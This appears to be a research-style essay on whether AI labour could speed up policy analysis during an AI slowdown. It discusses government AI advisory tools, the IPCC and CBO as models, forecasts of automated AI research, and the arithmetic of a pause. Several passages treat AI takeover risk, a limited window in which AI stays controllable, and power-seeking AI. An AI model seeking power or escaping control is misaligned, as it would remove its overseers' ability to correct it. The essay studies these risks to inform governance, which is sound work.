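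Public opinion also limits what officials can do with AI advice. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026) reports that a Collective Intelligence Project survey found high trust in AI that informs and advises, and lower trust in AI that acts on its own. Policy reports count as advice as long as people visibly make the decision. Familiarity may not raise trust much further. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 workers in which having an "AI boss" hardly changed their views on AI in government decisions, but factual information did.

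### How governments already use AI for advice

Civil servants have begun to use AI on documents that ministers read. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes a tool at Britain's Department for Business and Trade that checks draft submissions to ministers for unclear arguments and weak evidence. The tool links its answers to the exact page of a source, and the official who uses it still puts their name to the advice. The department is also working on a tool that would search trade precedents to help plan negotiations. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, lists two more British tools, one that groups the public's responses to consultations and one that helps officials plan a bill's passage through Parliament.

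Other parts of government are more cautious or less organised. Irish civil servants are allowed to use some AI tools, but not to generate answers to members of parliament or journalists (Hosford, 2026, *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*). Britain's Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to verify AI output and doesn't centrally track AI use in policy documents (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). If one of its papers turned out to contain an AI error, the ministry would have trouble finding others with the same fault, so one public mistake could discredit all its papers.

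The Regulatory Policy Committee (2025), an independent body that reviews the British government's estimates of what new rules will cost, reports that AI searches hundreds of the committee's past opinions much faster than staff can and writes acceptable first drafts of routine documents. But the committee could not get it to be suitably critical. Depending on the instructions, the AI either objected to everything or missed real gaps. It could check whether a department had followed the Treasury's method, but not whether the assumptions were defensible. Models have improved since December 2025, so some of this may no longer be true.

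The committee has also considered letting departments get AI feedback on drafts before the formal review. It worries that departments would learn to satisfy the AI instead of improving their analysis, and that early approval would create expectations about the final opinion. A trusted body can lose some of its standing if its judgement becomes easy to predict and imitate.

### How trusted reporting bodies work

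Some institutions have persuaded governments with opposing interests to rely on the same analysis. Two of the best known work in very different ways. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for 195 member governments. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) gives the US Congress cost estimates for bills.

The IPCC earns trust by involving governments throughout. They nominate experts and elect the bureau that chooses the authors, who are volunteers. Outside experts review the first draft, and both experts and governments review the second. Finally, government delegates and authors go through the summary for policymakers line by line until every government accepts it. A country that approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it later, which helps a great deal in negotiations. But this process also lets one determined government delay or soften a finding.

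Congress agreed on the CBO's procedure in 1974, and the parties don't have to agree on each finding. The leaders of the House and Senate appoint the director for a four-year term, and the director hires staff without regard to party. Managers review each estimate, and outside experts read some of the longer reports, but no politician approves the wording. The office makes no policy recommendations and publishes reviews of how accurate its past forecasts were. The law also requires it to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves, so its work reaches legislators when they need it.

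The closest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. About a hundred experts contribute, and advisers nominated by international organisations and some 30 countries comment on drafts. The writers have the final say on the content and, like the CBO, make no policy recommendations.

| | IPCC | CBO | International AI Safety Report |
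|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | A bureau that governments elect | A director whom congressional leaders appoint | The chair and the writing team's leaders |
| Who reviews | Experts and governments | Managers, and outside experts for some reports | Experts and government-nominated advisers |
| Who approves the wording | Governments, line by line, for the summary | The office itself | The writers |
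| How long it takes | Several years for a major report | Days to months for a bill | About a year for a full edition |

AI could speed up much of the IPCC's work. For the 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 papers and dealt with 78,007 review comments. AI could find relevant papers, group comments that make the same point, and draft replies for the authors to correct. It could also check whether a change in one chapter contradicts another chapter.

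The volume took about 42 months from the selection of authors to approval. Suppose, as a made-up example, that reading, writing and answering comments took 24 of those months, and that meetings and waiting for governments and reviewers took the other 18. If AI cut the time for the first group of tasks by three-quarters, the whole volume would take 24 months, and even if AI did those tasks instantly, it would still take 18.

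The final line-by-line approval took only two weeks, partly because governments had already commented on the drafts. Agreement can take much longer when interests clash. Through 2024 and 2025, governments repeatedly failed to agree on when the IPCC should deliver its next set of reports. They disagreed about whether the reports should be ready in time for a particular round of climate negotiations, and a better draft would not have settled that dispute.

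The International AI Safety Report avoids most of this delay by leaving the wording to its writers. An interim version came out about six months after the Bletchley summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Still, the writers finished the 2025 edition in early December 2024, and Bengio had to add a note about a new OpenAI model that appeared before publication. In October 2025 the team started publishing shorter updates between editions, and AI could help produce these monthly. But governments haven't endorsed the findings sentence by sentence, so any of them can ignore an unwelcome finding with little consequence.

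The CBO's procedure looks more useful than the IPCC's for AI-written reports during a slowdown. Governments could agree now on who picks the reviewers, which questions the reports must answer, what the reviewers check and when the reports are published. During the slowdown, AI and its reviewers could then produce a report in weeks, without governments having to negotiate each one. A treaty between the United States and China might still need an IPCC-style summary that both approve. That summary could be a few pages long and cover only the facts the treaty depends on, with everything else in reports that need no approval.

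### Are advocates scarcer than analysts?

Some people in AI governance think their field already has too much research. By one count, about 200 people in the United States work full time on AI governance research and about 56 on advocacy. They argue that research affects policy mainly by making advocates more persuasive, so its value depends on how many advocates there are. Much of the research is also several steps away from any particular bill. If they are right, adding millions of AI researchers would mostly produce reports that nobody takes to a legislator's office.

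If better research made each of the 56 advocates 10% more effective, it would help as much as hiring five or six more. With 560 advocates, the same research would help as much as hiring 56 more. An advocate made the count, using job titles and leaving out government staff, but the exact ratio matters little. The objection also fits the evidence from American cities, where staff knew the results but had no leader who made them a priority.

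This objection is weaker against AI labour than against human research. A person who spends a year on a paper can't spend that year meeting legislators, but having an AI system write the paper takes little human time. If AI took over most of the research, some of the 200 researchers could become advocates, while others would have to direct and review the AI's work.

AI could also make analysis more useful to policymakers. Spohn and colleagues used an AI model to examine nearly 16,000 research and policy documents. Fewer than 12% mentioned the political context and only about 30% gave the costs, although both influence officials. About 88% described the evaluation method, which has little influence on them. For the congressional committee, AI could turn one report on verification into a separate briefing for each member, which nobody has the staff to do by hand for every report. Each briefing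 could include the cost to programmes the member cares about, the likely objections from local companies and a question to ask at the next hearing.

But a briefing tailored to its reader can also slant the findings towards what that reader wants to hear. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, model AI advice that is slanted towards the user's politics. In their model, the slant matters most when a user's political preferences conflict with their beliefs about the facts, and better-informed users get advice that is less slanted. An institute could reduce this risk by tailoring only the section on what the findings mean for each member, and by publishing every version.

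Drafting legislation is probably a better use of extra AI labour than writing more reports. A legislator who accepts that data centres need monitoring still needs a bill that specifies which data centres are covered, who inspects them, what happens to trade secrets and which existing laws have to change. AI could draft twenty versions and search the law for an agency that already collects similar information. If it found one, the bill could extend an existing routine, and most of the changes the American cities adopted were to existing routines. Lawyers would still have to check the text, because a mistake in a definition could exempt the data centres that most need monitoring.

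AI might also help opponents find a compromise. Suppose one group of senators will not accept foreign inspectors in American data centres, and another will not accept an agreement without inspections. A negotiation tool might propose sealed equipment that both countries have examined and that reports only whether a limit has been broken. Getting such a proposal accepted would be harder than finding it. Negotiators have reason to hide how much they would concede, so the AI may have false information about their preferences, and each side may distrust a proposal from a model the other side chose. Both sides could run their own models and let a human mediator compare the results in confidence. Someone would still have to persuade voters and party leaders to accept the deal.

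A slowdown could help with this last step, because officials would have more time to read, ask questions and negotiate. A senator who can spare two hours a week for AI policy has 26 hours in three months and 104 in a year. If governments agreed to a slowdown, that would also show that leaders had made AI a priority, which is what the city employees said they needed most. But the sense of emergency behind the slowdown might fade once AI stopped improving so quickly, and senators might then spend those hours on something else. Advocates would have to keep AI on the agenda, which would be easier if the law imposing the slowdown also set dates for hearings, reports and votes.

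## Would there be enough time for it to matter?

The congressional committee might need a year to hear witnesses, choose between verification methods and pass a bill, even if the law set dates for hearings, reports and votes. AI can help only while it is both useful and controllable. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that her plan requires that there is such a period, that people notice it approaching, and that it lasts at least six months to a year without a drastic slowdown.

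The plan fails if AI goes from useful to vastly superhuman in days or weeks, because nobody would have time to respond. It also fails if AI becomes brilliant at AI R&D before it is good at anything else. Cotra compared such AI to AlphaFold, which is excellent at predicting how proteins fold but has no broader awareness. Systems this narrow might search almost blindly through possible AI designs until they found one that improved very quickly.

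So far, events have gone better than that. Current models can already find evidence, make forecasts and build models for policy analysts, although no company has fully automated its AI research. AI progress has also sped up gradually, over months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead lowered their estimate of the chance of a very fast explosion (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Their forecasting model had left out the need to train a new AI model before developers can benefit from better software.

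The order in which AI gains abilities could still be unlucky in a milder way. If AI learns to frame strategic questions well only shortly before it can do every other office job, there may be little time to use it for that framing, even if there is plenty of time to use it for literature reviews.

### Would anyone notice in time?

The condition that people notice the window in advance already looks doubtful. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains the warning threshold Anthropic has set itself for AI-driven acceleration. To meet it, progress in capabilities must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause.

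Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI below twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators.

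In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might have crossed the threshold by then. If they had, the public learned of it sixteen weeks late. That delay is 31% of a twelve-month window, or 62% of a six-month one.

Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so Anthropic's public statement may have been an honest judgement. If it was, more honesty wouldn't solve the problem, because an official who had decided to act only on a clear signal would still have waited through the whole summer.

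Cotra suggested some earlier signals in the interview. Companies now publish benchmark scores when they release a model, but she would rather they published their best internal scores every three months, whether or not they had released the model. She also wants to know what share of a company's code changes are both mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI, because that would show how much authority people had handed over to it. She doesn't expect benchmarks alone to make anyone sound the alarm, since models eventually reach the top of each one. Faster discovery inside the companies would be a much clearer sign, but it comes late.

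Even a clear sign has to convince sceptics of the whole idea, including prominent ones such as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. In *a distillation of ajeya cotra and arvind narayanan*, Cotra asks him to imagine AI systems inside the companies working at the level of team leaders, making procurement decisions and moving large sums of money, and he says this would substantially change his views. Outsiders could see it only if the companies reported it.

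Seventeen of the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced research abilities for internal use. The most common reason they gave was competitive advantage, followed by the shortage of computing. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, with researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the proportions are weak evidence about the profession as a whole.

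### The newest forecasts

Many people changed their forecasts in November because METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration.

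Cotra shows that if overall progress has doubled, researchers must be getting through much more than twice as much work. (She now works at METR, but not on this assessment.) A model's capabilities depend on how much computing goes into training it and on how efficiently researchers use that computing. Growth in computing doesn't explain the acceleration, so efficiency must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Researchers improve efficiency by having ideas and testing them, and the tests need computing too. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, efficiency gains rise with the square root of labour, so researchers must be doing 4 to 9 times as much work (2² to 3²). Faster progress also uses up the easiest discoveries sooner, so Cotra puts today's figure at around ten, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

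By Cotra's figure, Anthropic's researchers would do two and a half years' worth of work in three months, which is how long a committee might take to arrange a hearing. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In the October 2025 interview, she had expected AI that outperforms the best human experts at all remote work "probably in the early 2030s".

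The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts just as sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think AI will probably fully automate AI research in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They count AI research as fully automated when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

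The table gives the results of their separate methods, with the time remaining from 5 December 2026.

| Method | Full automation of AI research | Months away |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed forecasting model, matched to METR's estimate | February 2027 | about 2 |
| Recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 | 7–9 |
| Growing benefit from each gain in capability | July or December 2027 | 7–12 |
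| Trend in the share of Anthropic's R&D that AI has automated | Late 2027 | about 12 |
| Trend in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 | about 18 |

The window could extend past these dates, because AI that can replace AI researchers might remain controllable for some time, and policy analysts could use it if its developer let them. But control becomes less certain from then on, and progress would probably speed up. Every row of the table except the first leaves at least the six months that Cotra's plan needs, but few of the methods leave much more than a year.

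The rows are also less independent than they look, because METR's assessment was the biggest single influence on the new forecasts. Its evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. As of August, Epoch AI's independent tests had shown no speed-up.

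However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, therefore thinks AI could be less than a year from improving itself without human help, although he adds that the estimates could be wrong or an unexpected bottleneck could appear.

AI forecasts have changed a lot in one year. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, he and his colleagues judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the speed of their *AI 2027* scenario. In November, they calculated from METR's figures that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Under their own model, this had less than a 4% chance. Forecasts that move this far in three months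 could move back, so a government should have one plan for a window of six months and another for several years.

### What a pause would add

A simple illustrative calculation shows why even a short pause could yield a lot of extra AI labour. Suppose the labour available to policy analysts grows exponentially at a constant rate *g* until a deadline, when AI becomes too powerful to control or the committee has to vote. If the final rate of work is *r*, the rate *t* years before the deadline was *r* × e^(−*gt*), and the total work done before the deadline is *r*/*g*.

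Now suppose a pause holds AI at its final level and moves the deadline back by *D* years. It adds *rD* of work. The total rises from *r*/*g* to *r*/*g* + *rD*, which means that it grows by a factor of

1 + *gD*

If labour grows tenfold a year, *g* is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. All the work done before the deadline equals about five months of work at the final rate, because most of the labour arrives near the end. A five-month pause would therefore double the total. A three-month pause would multiply it by about 1.6, and a one-year pause by about 3.3.

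We can't directly measure how fast AI labour for policy analysis is growing, but AI companies' revenue gives a rough idea. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of eightfold in 2026. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year, though the AI Futures Project expected that growth to slow soon.

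| Yearly growth in AI labour | Three-month pause | One-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 4.7-fold | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 8-fold | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 10-fold | 1.6 | 3.3 |

Revenue probably understates the growth in labour, because each dollar buys more AI work every year. If revenue grew eightfold while the price of a given level of performance fell ninefold, customers content with last year's quality could buy 72 times as much work. A one-year pause would then multiply the total by about 5.3.

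The formula assumes that the pause comes at the last safe moment. If governments paused for a year when AI labour was still a tenth of its final level, the pause would add 23% to the total instead of 230%. Nobody will know exactly when the last safe moment is, so 230% is close to an upper limit.

Start-up delays would reduce the gain further. A foundation whose grants pass through several layers of approval could lose weeks before any work began. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that any plan requiring a large corporation to change course suddenly "is facing big headwinds", and Wiblin worried that companies might still be debating how to redirect their AI when time ran out.

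The next table applies these corrections to tenfold growth, with an assumed start-up delay of two months and assumed diminishing returns that make four times as much work worth only twice as much. The last row omits both corrections and shows the case where human review sets the limit and reviewers would otherwise have had a year.

| What limits the gain | Three-month pause | One-year pause |
|---|---|---|
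| Nothing but the amount of AI labour | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Start-up delay | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Start-up delay and diminishing returns | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Human review | 1.25 | 2.0 |

A two-month delay would take up most of a three-month pause, so organisations that haven't prepared would get little from it. A year-long pause would still leave ten months. The review row may be the most realistic, since experts can check only a fixed number of reports each month. Software companies have already run into this limit. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) describes a study in which AI agents wrote more code without producing more finished software, because human review absorbed the gains.

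The formula assumes that analysts would have used a constant share of the labour all along. It is too pessimistic if nobody would have directed any AI to a question before the deadline, because all the work people do on that question during the pause is then a gain.

The measures proposed by Anthropic and its head, Dario Amodei, would delay dangerous AI by much less than a year. Lifland (2026) modelled the effect of each in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait before a new model may help build its successors would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The second delay is longer because each new generation of models has to wait. Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

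Putting these delays into the formula, again with tenfold growth, gives a rough idea of the extra labour.

| Measure | Median delay | Extra AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | 3.5–5 months | 67–96% |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 4 weeks | 18% |
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days | 1–2% |

The last figure is small because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is on hold. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates that delay, but even a week would add about 4%. Anthropic's current commitments therefore do little for policy analysts by this route, whatever their effect on the company's own safety work.

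### What can people leave for later?

If far more AI labour is coming, people could save their own time for questions that can't wait for it. Some AI strategy researchers have worked out this argument in detail. There are more open questions than people can study, and AI will eventually increase the capacity for strategic research enormously. Work today on a question that could have waited may therefore be worth a tiny fraction as much as work on an urgent one.

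They propose that people focus on the period ending a month or two after the world's strategic research capacity reaches 100 times today's level. The extra month or two gives the new capacity time to produce results. Their rough guess is that this will take five years, with a range of about 1.5 to 15.

Capacity would have to grow about 2.5-fold a year to get there in five years, and about 21-fold a year to get there in a year and a half. At the tenfold rate in the example above, it would take two years. The November forecasts make the short end of the range more plausible. But capacity for strategic research could grow more slowly than AI labour in general, because somebody has to direct the labour to strategy and AI has to be good at strategy.

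The researchers want people to answer several kinds of questions now:

- How AI and the AI industry are likely to develop over the next few years, and which institutions will still work
- Whether AI that seeks power, coups or engineered diseases could become serious threats before superintelligence
- Which early choices will be hard to reverse
- Which kinds of work people should automate first, and how to do it well
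- What concepts people need to think clearly about AI systems and their risks

They would postpone most work on laws for living alongside superintelligent AI, on how to divide up resources in space, and on the details of how companies should treat AI systems that might have feelings. They would still want a quick first answer on each of these, in case the AI help never comes. They would not postpone work that takes a long time for reasons other than thinking, such as building a coalition.

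The committee can therefore leave the rules for inspecting data centres in a world with superintelligence until later, but it needs to decide now whether to fund monitoring equipment if engineers need three years to build it.

The forum reader who supposed even odds of such help accepted the argument in full only where people can be certain that AI will do over a hundred times as much work before anyone needs the results. At even odds, work today keeps about half its value. The best question of one kind is often more than twice as valuable as the best of another, so halving a question's value may not be a reason to drop it. At a 90% chance of help, work today keeps only about a tenth of its value, which is a strong reason to wait, but he found it hard to justify a probability that high for many questions.

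Besides an intelligence explosion inside a company that doesn't do this kind of work, he gave several reasons why the labour might not arrive in time:

- Outsiders might have no access to the best models.
- People might need the analysis earlier than they expected, for example because new ideas take time to win acceptance.
- AI's engineering skills might take off well before its conceptual and philosophical ones.

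He also worked out how a whole field should divide its effort, assuming that each doubling of the work on a question is worth the same. The value of a little more work is then inversely proportional to the amount already done, and the effort on each question should be proportional to the chance that no help arrives later. For example, suppose an institute with 16 analysts has three equally important questions, and the chances that AI will later take them over are 0%, 50% and 90%. It should assign ten analysts to the first, five to the second and one to the third. Six analysts would therefore work on questions that could be deferred, whereas a rule of dropping such questions would assign them none. He acknowledged that assuming either no help or overwhelming help is a simplification that might affect the result.

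One of the researchers agreed with the mathematics but questioned the setup of the problem. The researcher argued that someone working on a deferrable question should ask how much they could achieve if AI help doesn't arrive, which might be more or less than in other cases. They might also do better by making that help more likely.

The researcher also thought that a probability above 90% was often reasonable. People living before the Industrial Revolution could have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity to think about space strategy by the time anyone went to the Moon. Tools for strategic analysis are an obvious thing to build, and people will want them, so they will probably exist before AI has its most radical effects. The reader replied that he still found 90% hard to reach for most questions, but agreed that people could act to raise the chance.

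The Moon example works best for questions that only become urgent once technology is far more advanced. Nobody could have needed a lunar strategy before rockets existed. But Congress might have to vote on verification next year, whatever AI can do by then. For questions with a deadline, the reader's caution seems right, because capable models, access, direction and review all have to be in place before the vote.

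A slowdown would strengthen the case for waiting because it would allow more time for AI help to become available. If it raised the chance of getting that help from 50% to 75%, work done today on a question that can wait would keep a quarter of its value instead of half. But no agreement to slow down exists, so analysts who drop questions because they expect a slowdown are relying on an agreement that has yet to be made.

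### How long could a slowdown last?

Governments that wait for a late slowdown may no longer be able to impose one. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how this could happen. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a long halt, but most of the paper concerns practical obstacles that would also affect a short one.

Governments can enforce a limit on training because a frontier model takes perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, and they can find data centres of that size. But better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of capability, by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year according to estimates cited by Barnett. If governments set the limit at a tenth of the computing that a dangerous model now requires, developers could train such a model within the limit after 25 months at the slow rate, or less than seven months at the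 fast rate. A longer slowdown would also have to restrict research, which is much harder to inspect.

AI that can do research makes a slowdown even harder to enforce. Governments could interview the fairly small number of people who can advance the frontier, but they can't interview every copy of a model. A trained model can also run on a few chips, and according to Barnett, proving that a company has deleted every copy is an unsolved problem. So in a slowdown near human level, the systems that could help analysts most would also make enforcement hardest.

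Barnett's paper sorts the obstacles by how easily governments could undo them. A state's refusal to accept inspections and the political influence of AI companies are both reversible. Chips would be difficult to find again after they had spread around the world, and progress in algorithms or the release of a dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse. None of these obstacles has a clear point of no return, so Barnett recommends cheap preparations now, such as tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places and developing ways to monitor data centres.

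Rivals are the other threat. In his November essay, Amodei rejected a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His proposals are mostly domestic, and he believes people can build AI safely. Lifland thinks Amodei believes the right choices could make the risks very small without much international coordination, though Amodei doesn't say this outright.

Lifland disagrees. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the two countries would probably need an agreement. He wants companies to pause AI R&D as soon as possible, both to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious. Governments would then try very hard to negotiate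 a deal such as Plan A. If China refused and was determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

Both men are mainly concerned with safety research, and policy analysts need a somewhat different amount of time. In August, the AI Futures Project noted an analysis that put China's best models about seven months behind. If Chinese companies kept up their pace, an American pause could last about seven months before they caught up. With tenfold growth, a pause of that length would multiply the available AI labour by about 2.3, or about 2 after a two-month start-up delay. Analysts who had prepared could finish a good comparison of verification methods in that time, but it is far too short to develop the monitoring equipment, or for the two governments to trust each other enough to install it.

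A domestic slowdown could therefore produce the analysis needed for an international one, which would have to provide the remaining years. But the actual time could be longer or shorter than seven months. Chinese developers who learn from American models might slow down too if those models stopped improving. On the other hand, Lifland and his colleagues warn that if an American company soon trains AI that can fully automate research, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the model.

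### Should people plan for the shortest window?

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from January, gives reasons to hesitate before concluding from the November forecasts that everyone should prepare for 2027. It compares how much good someone's effort would do in worlds where AI R&D becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each world is.

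The usual argument for focusing on the shortest timeline is that few people are prepared for it and the risk of an AI takeover is higher. But later timelines give people more time to gain money, staff and understanding. An intelligence explosion that starts later would probably also be slower, partly because it both starts later and moves more slowly when AI improvements are hard to find. Organisations would then have longer to use AI labour under human control. In the 2027 scenario, Forethought expects little time for that, and most of the money available for AI safety would probably go unspent.

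The best focus therefore depends on what someone can contribute. Forethought concludes that efforts to prevent a takeover probably matter most if full automation is two to ten years away. Within that range, people who can start work immediately have the most effect if it is closer to two years away, and funders if it is closer to ten. Efforts to improve the future in other ways, such as better public reasoning, probably matter most if full automation is more than ten years away.

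Forethought also estimates that a future without a takeover would be 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a small group would be less likely to seize power. Suppose a foundation could reduce the risk of takeover by two percentage points in the 2035 scenario and by one in the 2027 scenario. If a future without a takeover is worth 40% more in the 2035 scenario, the foundation's money would do 2.8 times as much good in that scenario. The foundation should still give priority to the 2027 scenario if it thinks that scenario is more than 2.8 times as likely.

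Those probabilities have changed since January. A foundation that accepts the November forecasts might well find 2027 more than 2.8 times as likely as 2035, while one that gives more weight to Epoch AI's tests might not. An arms-control expert who could brief the committee this winter has less reason to hesitate, because their help matters most if the window is short and is still useful if it is long.
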